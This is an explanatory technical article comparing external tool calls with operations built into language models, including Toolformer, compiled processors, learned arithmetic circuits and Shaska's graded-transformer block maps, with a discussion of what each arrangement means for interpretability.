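# Extrinsic and intrinsic tool use in language models: symbolic operations inside the network and what they do to interpretability

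## What separates a tool outside a model from an operation inside it?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. When a task needs an exact calculation, developers often connect the model to an ordinary program such as a calculator. In this arrangement, called extrinsic tool use, the model writes a request, the program runs, and the result returns to the model as text. An intrinsic operation instead runs within the network, either in its weights (the numbers that training normally sets) or in a module that acts directly on the values passing between its layers. *Internalizing Tools as Morphisms in Graded Transformers* (Shaska, 2025) uses the same two adjectives and proposes turning external tools into internal operations, partly to make the resulting model easier to interpret.

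Internal operations already exist in working models. By November 2026, programmers had built a calculator, a processor and a small story-writing network into existing language models. Researchers had also found an addition mechanism that one model had learned during training.

### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The network replaces every token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B for its experiments, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A question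 of seven tokens therefore produces 224 hidden states, or a little over 900,000 numbers.

Each layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state it receives, so a single running vector passes from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. They use "hidden state" and "residual stream" loosely, and *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) treats the two terms as synonyms.

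Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. It scores earlier tokens for relevance to the current one and brings in a weighted mixture of information from their hidden states. The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. The Poggio Lab at MIT compares attention to a computer fetching data and the feed-forward layer to the processor that computes on it. In "3 + 5 =", attention can bring the 3, the 5 and the plus sign together at the last position, and a feed-forward layer can combine them there.

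Most of the computation in both parts consists of linear maps. A linear map multiplies a vector by a fixed table of numbers, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If a vector contains 3 and 5 as plain quantities, a linear map can add them, and the same map can add any other pair. No single linear map can multiply every such pair, so the network needs the nonlinear step between the two linear maps in a feed-forward layer.

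After the last layer, the network converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.9 after "3 + 5 =", the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives "8" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training changes the weights, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the average loss.

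A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to recover some property from a model's hidden states, such as which number the text mentions. A linear probe uses only a linear map. When a probe succeeds, the information is present in the hidden state, though the model may not use it.

In programming, a type is the declared kind of a value, such as a whole number or a string of characters, and software can reject a value of the wrong type before using it. Hidden states have no declared types. The same 4,096 numbers hold grammar, topic, quantity and everything else. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing* nonetheless treats one part of the hidden space as a variable with a fixed meaning, and Shaska's graded transformer would reserve labelled parts of the space for declared kinds of content.

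### The sum 3 + 5 as an external call

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models after their initial training on text, describes the loop that current systems use. For a calculator, the loop runs as follows.

1. The developer puts a description of the calculator into the model's input: its name, its purpose and the type of argument it accepts.
2. The model generates a request token by token, for instance `calculator("3 + 5")`.
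3. The orchestrator, a program that surrounds the model, recognises a complete request and stops the generation of text.
4. The calculator turns the characters into two numbers, adds them and returns 8.
5. The orchestrator appends the result to the sequence as text.
6. The model continues from the longer sequence and generates the rest of the answer.

The calculator does the addition in the fourth step, while the network is idle. The two exchange only text. A developer can log the request and the result, and rerun the calculator to confirm that it returns 8. The log does not show how the network arrived at the request "3 + 5", or whether it relied on the 8 when it composed the answer.

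The boundary between a model and an outside tool already has types. Lambert uses the term "function calling" when the arguments must match a declared format, and many production systems force the model's output into that format as it generates. This prevents malformed requests, but not well-formed requests for the wrong sum. If the model writes "3 + 6" when it should write "3 + 5", the request still matches the format.

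The boundary also limits training. Gradient-based training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, but it cannot trace that effect through a program that takes in and returns characters. Shaska objects that an external calculator is not differentiable and lies outside the model's representation space. Developers do not try to train through the tool. Lambert explains that they usually exclude its output from the loss, so the model learns to write requests and use results without learning to predict what the calculator will return.

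### How Toolformer learned when to call

A model needs examples of good tool requests before it can produce them reliably, and human-written examples are expensive. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model write its own. They started with GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion weights, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator. Every tool had to accept and return text.

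They first showed the model a few demonstrations and had it insert candidate tool calls into a large body of ordinary text. They then ran every call and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict. One of their examples is a sentence about 1,400 participants, of whom 400, "or 29%", passed a test. A call that divides 400 by 1,400 and returns 0.29 just before "29%" should make that figure much easier to predict.

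The filter compares two losses over the text after the call. L⁺ is the loss when the model has both the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without that help, taken as the lower of two values: the loss with no call at all, and the loss with the call but no result. A call stays in the training data if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researchers choose for each tool. Only the next five tokens count, and the nearest counts most, with a third of the total weight. Suppose that the result 0.29 raises the probability of "29" from 0.05 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The loss on that token falls by about 2.8, and a third of this is about 0.92. The call would pass a threshold of 0.5 and fail a threshold of 1. Few calculator calls got through: 3,680 at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1 and 138 at 2, from texts that the researchers had already narrowed to those with at least three numbers.

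Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the same texts with the surviving calls written into them. When the trained model generates an arrow token after a call, the software pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the response and lets the model continue. The filter measures only how much a call helps next-token prediction, not whether its result is true or whether a person would have wanted it. The system is now obsolete, but Lambert still lists this kind of self-labelling among the sources of tool-use training data.

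### What counts as a tool

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found that researchers used the word "tool" in different ways. Its own definition, which has become a convenient reference point, is that a tool is a function interface to a computer program that runs outside the language model. The model uses the tool by generating the function call and its arguments. A function here takes an input and returns an output, as a calculator takes a formula and returns a number.

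Wang and colleagues note that a neural network counts as a tool under this definition if it has a programmatic interface, and Toolformer's question-answering tool was another language model. Whether an operation is outside or inside the model therefore depends on where it runs and how values reach it, not on whether it is symbolic or neural.

Wang and colleagues also sort tools by what they do. Some fetch information from the world, such as the current time, some change the world, for instance by publishing a post, and others only compute. The case for moving a tool inside the model applies only to those that compute, because no setting of the weights can supply tomorrow's weather report or send an email.

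### Where the same sum could run inside

A symbolic module can take its input from a model's hidden states, without the model writing a request. Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained a linear encoder that converts the hidden state of the latest token at layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B into a structured vector, from which their software can retrieve the digits of two numbers and the type of problem. An ordinary Python function computes the answer, and a linear decoder turns it back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The system averages that vector with the original hidden state, and the remaining layers process the result. IAIFI, an institute for physics and AI research, describes a related system from MIT, OccamLLM, in which hidden states directly set up a symbolic calculator.

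The Python function in Dhanraj and Eliasmith's system is an ordinary program, like an external calculator. The operation is intrinsic because its interface with the model carries vectors, whereas a tool call carries text. The system would not use the module for 3 + 5, because they left addition out of the module's training to test whether it would damage problems it was not built for. When the encoded problem type resembles none of the trained ones, the model proceeds as if the module were absent.

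The sum can also run in compiled weights, which a compiler calculates from the description of a program, without training data. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) compiles a complete processor into 11 layers and places them in front of the 32 layers of Qwen 3.5 4B, an open model from Alibaba. The model writes a tool call in the usual format, but the added layers do the arithmetic instead of an outside program, carrying out the processor's instructions while the model generates tokens. For each instruction, one token identifies a row of memory, another gives the value to store there, and a further token ends the instruction. These tokens form an execution trace, a written record of the running program. *Loom* (2026) describes a WebAssembly interpreter built into a small transformer, which leaves a growing trace of the same general kind.

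A model can run operations compiled into its weights without writing out the intermediate steps as text. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compiles a small trained story generator into added layers, so that a single pass through the network produces the next character of the story. The paper contrasts this with an earlier system that ran a story generator as a program on a compiled processor and used roughly 25,000 tokens for each character. In LM2, the thousands of intermediate values behind each character do not appear as text. A separate conventional program outside the network still routes story requests to the compiled layers.

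A developer can also attach a module to a trained model without changing the original weights. In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) had an AI coding agent write small modules, including a calculator, and attach them to small open models. Each module stays off until a task needs it, and while it is off, the model's output is identical to the original's. Some modules put an intermediate result directly into the network's activations, the values it computes as it runs, without writing any text. A module can be both compiled and attached, as Agrawal's processor is, because "compiled" describes where the weights came from and "attached" describes how they joined the model.

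Finally, the model may have learned to add without help. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the feed-forward layer at layer 18, take part in the addition across several tasks. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work, calls the mechanism an "addition module" and notes that everything happens in one pass through the network, so the model writes no steps. Nobody designed this module either, and researchers gave it that name after studying its behaviour.

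### What an observer can see and check

"Inside" therefore covers a Python function, a compiled processor, an attached module and a cluster of learned neurons. An observer who knows only that an operation is internal can't predict how much of it will be visible. Agrawal's processor writes out more of its intermediate steps than an external calculator, which logs only a request and a result, but the addition in Llama 3.1 8B leaves no text beyond the answer.

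Anyone who has the weights can record every number in the network. The software engineer Nelson Elhage, on the blog Made of Bugs, compares this to reverse-engineering a program without its source code, where every step can be observed and the hard part is recovering the algorithm and naming its pieces in a way that helps people predict what the system will do. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, in Transformer Circuits Thread, attributes part of the difficulty to networks packing many features into the same neurons, so that what one neuron contributes changes with the context.

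A module with a known program inside it seems to avoid this problem, and Shaska counts interpretability among the benefits of such a design, as do Dhanraj and Eliasmith. But the program covers only one of three steps. When a network calculates 3 + 5 internally, an encoder or earlier layer has to deliver the 3 and the 5, the module has to add them, and later layers have to use the 8. An engineer can test the middle step alone by feeding the module known numbers, but the other two steps run through unlabeled hidden states. A learned mechanism has no separate program to test. Comparing the arrangements therefore means asking which of these steps an observer can see in each one, and what experiment would reveal that a module doesn't perform the operation it is labeled with.

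## What can a model do with external tools that it cannot do alone?

External tools help a model in different ways, only some of which an internal operation could reproduce. A calculator makes arithmetic exact, a database supplies facts that the network never stored, and a file holds notes that would not fit in the model's memory. Since 2025, researchers have proved results about what such tools add and tried to measure it.

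### Answers that a model could otherwise only guess

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compare a model that can run Python with the same model working in text alone. They define a model's empirical support as the set of outputs it produces with at least some small probability ε. In principle a tool cannot shrink this set, because the model need not call it. To prove that a tool can enlarge the set, they use a random oracle, an imaginary function from cryptography that assigns each input a fixed random string of m bits.

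A model connected to the oracle gets the right string with one call. A model without it has to guess, and guesses correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the two models are otherwise identical, then for a complete correct solution y,

q(y) = p(y) × 2⁻ᵐ,

where p is the probability with the tool and q the probability without it. For a string of 20 bits, the text-only model is already about a million times less likely to produce the solution. Whatever p(y) is, a long enough string pushes q(y) below some threshold ε that p(y) still meets.

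The oracle is unpredictable by definition, so this proof covers information that the model lacks and cannot work out. Arithmetic is different because it follows known procedures. Even SHA-256, the hash function that Lin and Xu give as a practical counterpart of the oracle, is a published procedure that a large enough network could carry out. The proof therefore does not establish whether a calculator has to be external to the model.

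Lin and Xu also argue that a program can express a long calculation in far fewer tokens than prose. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, but a model that describes every check in words needs tokens in proportion to the number of checks. For any token limit, some problems are too long to work through in words but still fit as a program. This is a good argument against doing long calculations in prose, but a weaker one against using an operation in the weights, which may not require any written steps.

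Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The model could run Python as it worked. They compared it with the original text-only model on 512 hard competition problems, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the model with Python solved 51.3% of the problems and the text-only model solved 35.9%. With 256 attempts, they solved 82.0% and 68.4%. Only the model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems within 256 attempts, and only the text-only model solved another 1.8%.

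Only the tool-using model had the extra training, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tools. Lin and Xu rely on earlier findings that reinforcement learning on text alone improves a model's first attempt but adds little when the model gets hundreds of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) supports their reading. With matched training data, reinforcement learning widened the range of multi-step tasks that tool-using models could solve, and the gain came from better reasoning, not better retrieval.

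Python also helped on problems that looked unsuited to computation, where the gap after 256 attempts was still about 9 percentage points. In one problem better suited to a program, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon would fit inside a circle. It derived an equation in text, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs.

### Facts in weights and facts in a database

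Anything a model stores in its weights takes up room there. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, turn this into a bound by counting. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person's birthplace. A model with P weights of b bits each has at most 2ᵇᴾ possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every possible collection of facts. It follows that

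P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ,

where N is the number of names, Vₐ is the number of values that attribute a can take, and the sum runs over all the attributes.

Houliston and colleagues ran experiments with invented people, each with a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), or about 31 bits per person. They cite an estimate that language models store about two bits per weight in practice. At that rate, a thousand people need about 15,600 weights, and two thousand need twice as many. Facts that follow a pattern take less room, so smaller models could learn them when members of a family tended to share a birthplace, an address and an occupation.

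A model with a database has much less to learn because the database stores the facts. The model must recognise which attribute a question concerns, copy the person's name into a query and copy the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer of at most eight layers that does this. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people or possible values.

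To test the theory, they trained small transformers from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 weights, and looked for the smallest that could answer at least 95% of the questions. Without a database, the required size kept growing by roughly eight weights per fact, but with one it levelled off once there were about 1,000 facts. Tool-using models trained on fewer facts than that had mostly memorised their training data and did badly on new databases, while those trained on more had learned to write queries that worked on databases they had never seen.

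Memorising new facts also damaged the general abilities of existing models. When Houliston and colleagues taught up to 50,000 facts to models with as many as 8 billion weights, the models' scores fell on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for sentences. The smaller models' scores fell most. Learning to query the database took fewer than 20 training steps and left the scores almost unchanged. Memorised answers are faster, though, because the model doesn't have to write a query or wait for a reply.

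The bound applies to any block of weights, so an internal lookup module for a million unrelated facts would have to store all of them. The bound does not rule out an internal calculator, because addition follows a rule and the network does not need to store the sums.

### Memory that grows with the problem

Some calculations need more working memory as the input gets longer. This is a particular problem for recurrent models, which read one token at a time and have a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer's memory grows because it keeps values for every earlier token. The best-known modern recurrent models are state space models such as Mamba. They need little compute to run on long texts, but a model with B bits of memory has at most 2ᴮ possible states.

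In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out how two kinds of tool affect this limit. One kind has a finite number of states and exchanges only a finite set of commands and replies with the model. A slightly larger model can do without such a tool by tracking the tool's state along with its own and updating both at each step. For a tool with |M| states, the model needs log₂|M| extra bits, rounded up, plus a small constant, so a tool with 1,000 states would require about ten.

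A calculator that accepts only ten-digit numbers fits this description, so a model could in principle do the same calculations internally. But Zubić and colleagues count the memory this requires and not the size of the rules that update it, and their proof leaves open whether training would find such a model.

The other tool they study is an unlimited tape, which the model can read, write and move along one cell at a time. With the tape, recurrent models become Turing complete, meaning that for any program a computer could run, there is a model that can carry it out. Without the tape, a model checking whether two strings of n bits are identical must be in a different state after each of the 2ⁿ possible first strings, or it would treat two of them as the same. That requires only n bits of memory, but no fixed model has enough for every n. One small model can use the tape to compare strings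 of any length, bit by bit.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for tasks where the number of possible answers grows with the size of the problem, such as adding longer and longer numbers. A model with fixed memory eventually fails at these tasks, even if it writes out its reasoning or makes a single tool call. Repeated calls to a memory tool remove the limit.

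Researchers trained Mamba on additions of up to five digits, with a tool that moved pointers along the text and read the digit under each one. The model then added 1,000-digit numbers without error, while a transformer with the same training failed. The tool only fetched the digits and the network added them, whereas a calculator does the arithmetic for the model. The training examples spelled out every step of long addition, so the model did not have to discover the method. Results were weaker on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. After training on up to 8 disks, the best Mamba run solved 49% of the puzzles with 12.

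*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed numerical precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, even if it writes out its steps. With limited precision, the numbers that encode a token's position eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero. Most earlier proofs that transformers are Turing complete let the network grow with the length of the input. The paper shows that a fixed-precision transformer can also be Turing complete if a surrounding program calls it in a loop and stores the intermediate results.

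In a test on arithmetic expressions, a language model chose and computed one operation at a time, and ordinary code wrote each result back into the expression. This loop raised accuracy on expressions with 30 operators by 18 to 35 percentage points in three models. On short expressions it sometimes failed to help or lowered accuracy, because each extra step was another chance to make a mistake. For GLM4.5-air, the model that gained most, the loop reduced mathematical failures from 341 to 126 over 1,300 expressions. Of the remaining failures, 66 were arithmetic errors, which keeping better track of the expression could not prevent.

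### Better notation or better execution?

When a model solves a problem with Python, it writes its solution as code instead of prose, and an interpreter runs the code. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* by adding an intermediate condition, in which the model wrote a program and then worked out its result without running it. They tested six models on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks, and two stronger models on a subset of 350.

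| Arrangement | Six models together | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons in ordinary language | 17.2% | 42.6% | 52.7% |
| Model writes a program and simulates it | 17.4% | 41.4% | 73.4% |
| Python runs the program | 48.8% | 54.0% | 77.5% |

Changing the notation gained the six models about 0.15 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Running the same programs in Python gained them another 31.5 points. Python succeeded where the model's simulation failed in 33.1% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 1.6%. Nearly all the benefit for these models therefore came from reliable execution.

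Running a program reliably does not help if the program is wrong. All three arrangements scored zero on 10 of the 40 tasks. About 70% of the Python route's execution failures were programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer.

The result may also depend on the model. The six models in the main test were mostly small or old, including GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern with a smaller gain from Python. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to gain most from the notation, but its percentages are based on 330 answers in ordinary language, 158 simulated programs and 138 executed ones. These groups are too unequal to show how much the notation contributed.

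A tool can make a model's final answers more accurate while making its written reasoning worse. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) found that a code interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points. The models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical ones, and their reasoning became less coherent the more often they called the tool.

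### What an internal operation could match

The interpreter in Tong and colleagues' experiment helped because it executed each program without errors. A symbolic module or compiled processor inside the network can be just as exact, at least for inputs within its size limits, but the rest of the network would still have to give it the right program and numbers.

An operation inside the network could also save time by avoiding a call to an external service. *ToolWeaver* (2026) puts a typical call at hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. But Agrawal's compiled processor needs several tokens for each instruction, so a long program could take far longer there than on an ordinary computer.

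A fixed network's weights can hold only a limited number of facts, and its working memory can hold no more than the longest text it can process. An external store can keep growing, and the model needs to read only a small part of it at a time.

An internal operation also cannot supply fresh data or act on the world. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) lists frozen knowledge, the inability to take actions and unreliable addition among the basic limitations of language models. Of these three limitations, better internal computation can fix only unreliable addition. Lin and Xu extend their random-oracle argument to web searches, arguing that a model can only guess what a page contains without the search.

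## How would typed operations inside the hidden space work?

A calculator inside the network has to read its numbers from the hidden state, where nothing ordinarily marks them. In November 2025 the mathematician Tony Shaska proposed dividing the hidden state into labelled parts, called grades, each reserved for one kind of content. Operations called block maps would carry content from one grade to another and take the place of external tools. The proposal is a mathematical design with worked examples and pseudocode but no measurements from a trained model, and Shaska's web page lists the paper as in progress.

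### Where the grades come from

*Graded Neural Networks* (Shaska, 2025) illustrates grading, an old idea in algebra, with polynomials in x and y. A quadratic such as x² + xy + y² has three coefficients and a cubic has four, so the coefficients of one quadratic and one cubic together form a vector of seven numbers. The first three belong to grade 2 and the other four to grade 3. Multiplying by x turns every quadratic into a cubic, so it maps grade 2 to grade 3 and can be done with a matrix of four rows and three columns.

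The motivation was a problem about algebraic curves. Neural networks predicted properties of these curves, such as their symmetries, with 40% accuracy from the raw coefficients and 99% accuracy from four standard quantities with grades 2, 4, 6 and 10. Shaska points out that mathematicians would expect this, because the four quantities already determine which curves are equivalent. The result shows that better inputs help, but not that a network with graded layers beats an ordinary one.

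*Graded Transformers* (Shaska, 2025) applied the idea to language models. A grade there is still a number that sets how much the model enlarges one coordinate of each token's vector before an ordinary transformer processes it. In one example, each word of "The cat sleeps" has four coordinates, and the model multiplies them by 2, 1.5, 1 and 1 to emphasise features that mark the main word of a phrase. An ordinary transformer could learn the same scaling, so this version adds no new operation. The November paper adds operations by making the grade a label, such as "language" or "number", for a whole block of coordinates.

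### Grades and block maps

The design writes the hidden space V as a direct sum:

V = ⊕ V_g, with one part V_g for each grade g.

"Direct sum" means that every hidden state z can be written in exactly one way as a sum of pieces z_g, one from each grade's subspace V_g. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, a designer might reserve 3,072 for language, 512 for numbers and 512 for retrieved facts.

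The designer also lists the permitted transitions, which are ordered pairs of grades. If the pair (g, h) is on the list, the model may have a block map

φ: V_g → V_h,

which reads only z_g and writes only to V_h. In the simplest case φ is linear, so it is a table of weights with a column for each coordinate of V_g and a row for each coordinate of V_h. Within the table for a whole layer, φ fills one rectangular block, and every forbidden transition is a block of zeros.

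One of Shaska's examples has three grades, for language, numbers and retrieval. Block maps connect language to numbers and language to retrieval, in both directions. If these are the only transitions listed, a number has to return to the language part before it can pass into the retrieval part.

Forbidding transitions also saves weights. Suppose a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 16 grades of 256 numbers each. A full table connecting all the numbers needs about 16.8 million weights, but a block connecting one grade to another needs only 65,536. If the grades are numbered and the design permits three step sizes between them, with one shared block for each size, the total is about 197,000. This sharing suits grades with a natural order, such as polynomial degrees. Grades such as "language" and "number" have no such order, so each transition between them would need its own block.

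Shaska divides attention and feed-forward layers in the same way. In graded attention, for example, the language part of one token could search the number parts of earlier tokens. The feed-forward blocks include a nonlinear step, although most of the theory assumes linear block maps.

### Measuring whether an operation helps

Applying a block map replaces the content of the destination grade:

z⁺ = z − z_h + φ(z_g).

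The model replaces the old piece z_h with the result of φ and leaves every other grade, including the source grade, unchanged. An ordinary layer, by contrast, adds its update to the residual stream, so the old content remains in the sum.

To decide whether the replacement was worthwhile, the design compares the next-token loss before and after it:

ΔL = L(z) − L(z⁺).

Shaska calls this difference the utility. If a block map raises the probability of the correct next token from 0.2 to 0.9, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.11 and the utility is 1.50. A negative utility means the operation made the prediction worse. Under the simplest rule, the model applies a block map only when ΔL > τ, where τ is a nonnegative threshold for that transition.

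The rule closely resembles Toolformer's filter, which kept a tool call if its result lowered the loss by at least a set amount. But Schick and colleagues used the filter only to prepare training data. Their finished model starts a call by generating the token that opens one, without comparing losses. In their tests, they let it do so whenever that token was among the ten most likely next tokens.

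In the typed design, the comparison takes place inside the layer. It requires the correct next token, which the pseudocode takes as an input. That token is available in training text but not when the model generates new text, so the model would then have to choose operations from the context alone.

### The router

The router combines the utility with a score that it can calculate from the context. For each permitted transition, the learned score is

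s = uᵀ W v,

where u summarises the preceding text, v summarises the source piece z_g, and W is a table of weights for that transition. The router then adds β(ΔL − τ) to the score. The number β controls how strongly the utility counts.

A softmax turns the adjusted scores into weights that add up to 1. It divides each score by a temperature T, raises e to that power, and then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The table below gives an invented example with three candidates, where every learned score is 0 and every threshold is 0.1. The example uses the pseudocode's default values, β = 5 and T = 1.

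| Block map | Utility | Adjusted score | Router weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language to number | 0.6 | 2.5 | 90% |
| Language to retrieval | 0.1 | 0 | 7% |
| Number to language | −0.1 | −1 | 3% |

A larger β or a lower temperature moves more of the weight to the best candidate. The weights add up to 1, so the softmax applies something even when every candidate does harm, unless one of the permitted maps leaves the state unchanged. Shaska also offers a separate gate for each transition, and these gates can all be nearly closed at once.

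With α as the router's weight for each transition, the blended update is

z_new = z + Σ α (φ(z_g) − z_h).

Suppose that the number grade contains a 4, the block map produces a 1, and the router gives this map a weight of 0.9 and every other map into the number grade a weight of zero. The grade then contains 0.9 times the vector for 1 plus 0.1 times the vector for 4, which is not the code for any digit. Choosing a single winner avoids such mixtures, but a tiny change in the scores then usually leaves the winner the same, so gradient-based training gets little signal. The design therefore uses soft weights in training and treats the single choice as a limiting case.

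### The training objective

Training minimises a sum of three terms, averaged over the tokens in a batch:

L_total = L + λ Σ ψ(τ − ΔL) + μ Ω(α).

The first term, L, is the ordinary next-token loss.

The second penalises block maps whose utility falls short of their threshold. The function ψ(x) = log(1 + e^(βx)) is close to zero when the utility is well above the threshold and grows almost linearly when the utility is far below it. In the invented case above, the penalty is 0.08 for the map from language to number and 1.31 for the map from number to language. The number λ sets the weight of these penalties.

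The third term is the sparsity penalty, which has its own strength μ and is meant to make the router concentrate on a few operations. One choice for Ω is entropy, which is high when the weights are spread out. Three equal weights have an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 90%, 7% and 3% have 0.39.

The second term sums over every permitted block map at every token, whether or not the router selects it. A block map for arithmetic therefore adds to the loss even on a sentence that contains no numbers. Training would push it to be slightly useful at every token, which works against specialising it for arithmetic.

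Measuring utility also takes extra computation, because the model has to try every permitted transition. Four transitions in each of 32 layers would mean 128 extra loss calculations at every training step. The pseudocode limits this computation by converting the layer's state into next-token probabilities without running the later layers. It therefore measures whether an operation helps immediately, and can miss one whose result only a later layer would use.

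### Adding 2 to 4, modulo 5

The paper's smallest complete example is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Modulo 5, the digits are 0 to 4, and 4 + 2 = 1. The language grade and the number grade each have five coordinates. A one-hot vector represents each digit with a 1 in the matching position and zeros elsewhere, so (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) is 0 and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) is 4.

The program that adds 2 has three steps, each a block map. The first copies the digit from the language grade to the number grade. The second stays within the number grade and moves the 1 two places to the right, wrapping around at the end. The third copies the result back to the language grade.

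| After this step | Language grade | Number grade |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Copy to the number grade | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Shift by 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Copy back | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |

The shift is multiplication by this table, called A₂:

```
0 0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0 1
1 0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
```

The last column corresponds to the digit 4. Its single 1 is in the second row, which corresponds to the digit 1.

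The tables combine the way addition does. Applying A₂ twice is the same as applying A₄, and swapping the rows and columns of A₂ gives the table that subtracts 2. If the model uses the coordinates of the language grade directly as scores for the five possible next digits, the program raises the probability of the correct digit from about 15% to 40%. The loss falls from 1.90 to 0.90, a utility of 1. Multiplying the scores by a larger number would bring the final loss closer to zero.

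The 2 is built into the table, so adding 3 requires a different table. To add any two digits, the model would need a table for each possible second digit, and the router would have to read that digit from the text and select the matching table. The tables in the paper are written by hand rather than learned through training.

### Retrieval and bracket depth

The retrieval example uses a small, finite store of values inside the model, each with a key, so it is a lookup table rather than a search engine. A block map turns the language grade of the hidden state into a query, compares it with every key and converts the scores into weights. A second block map writes the weighted mixture of values back into the language grade. If two keys score 2 and 1, an ordinary softmax gives the higher-scoring key 73% of the weight, and dividing the temperature by five raises this to 99%. Shaska shows that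 retrieval lowers the loss when the right key scores clearly higher than the others and its value makes the correct next token more likely.

The bracket example keeps a single number, which goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. For "(()())" the number runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. While it is above zero, a closing bracket can still come next. Shaska describes this as a substitute for a stack, the structure that programs use to keep track of nested items. A single count is enough for one kind of bracket, but not for a mix of round and square brackets, because "([" and "[(" both give a count of 2 but need different closing brackets next.

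### From tools to block maps

Shaska uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them, to connect these operations with external tools. Mathematicians call the arrows morphisms, which explains the paper's title. Outside the model, the objects are types of data, such as text or whole numbers, and each tool is an arrow from its input type to its output type. Inside the model, the objects are grades and the arrows are block maps.

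The mapping assigns a grade to every data type and a block map to every tool. A calculator that takes text and returns a whole number becomes a block map from the language grade to the number grade. Each type also needs an encoder that maps a value into its grade and a decoder that recovers the original value, at least approximately.

The mapping preserves chains of calls, so if one tool's output is the next tool's input, the combined tool corresponds to the first block map followed by the second. For example, an external system working modulo 5 that adds 2 to 3 and then adds 4 makes two calls, with results 0 and 4. Inside the model, multiplying the tables for adding 2 and adding 4 gives the table for adding 1, which takes 3 to 4 in one step. A tool that returns its input unchanged corresponds to a block map that changes nothing. Two different tools with the same input and output types always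 correspond to different block maps.

Shaska calls Toolformer a special case of this framework. Each tool call would become a block map, a sequence of calls would become a composition of those maps, and the loss filter would become the utility threshold. However, the mathematics assumes that a block map already reproduces each tool, so it does not show how to build one. That is a large assumption for Toolformer, whose translator is a neural network with 600 million weights and whose search engine looks through a copy of Wikipedia. Even its calculator multiplies and divides, which no single linear map can do for every pair of numbers.

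### The claimed benefits

The first benefit Shaska claims is differentiability. Training can trace errors back through a block map, but not through an external calculator. The layers around an exact operation would benefit most. The table for adding 2 is already correct, so training could only make it worse. But if an earlier layer outputs a 3 when the text contains a 4, training can trace the error back through the table and correct that layer.

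Shaska also claims type safety. The router gives every forbidden transition a weight of exactly zero, and a permitted block map can write only to its declared grade. These rules control where a vector goes but don't check what it contains. The number grade can hold (0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0), which is not the code for any digit, or a valid 3 when the correct value is 4. External tool calls have the same weakness. Labeling a grade "number" also doesn't guarantee that training will store numbers there. Shaska's open problems include how to identify the grades uniquely and how to detect when the division between them has broken down.

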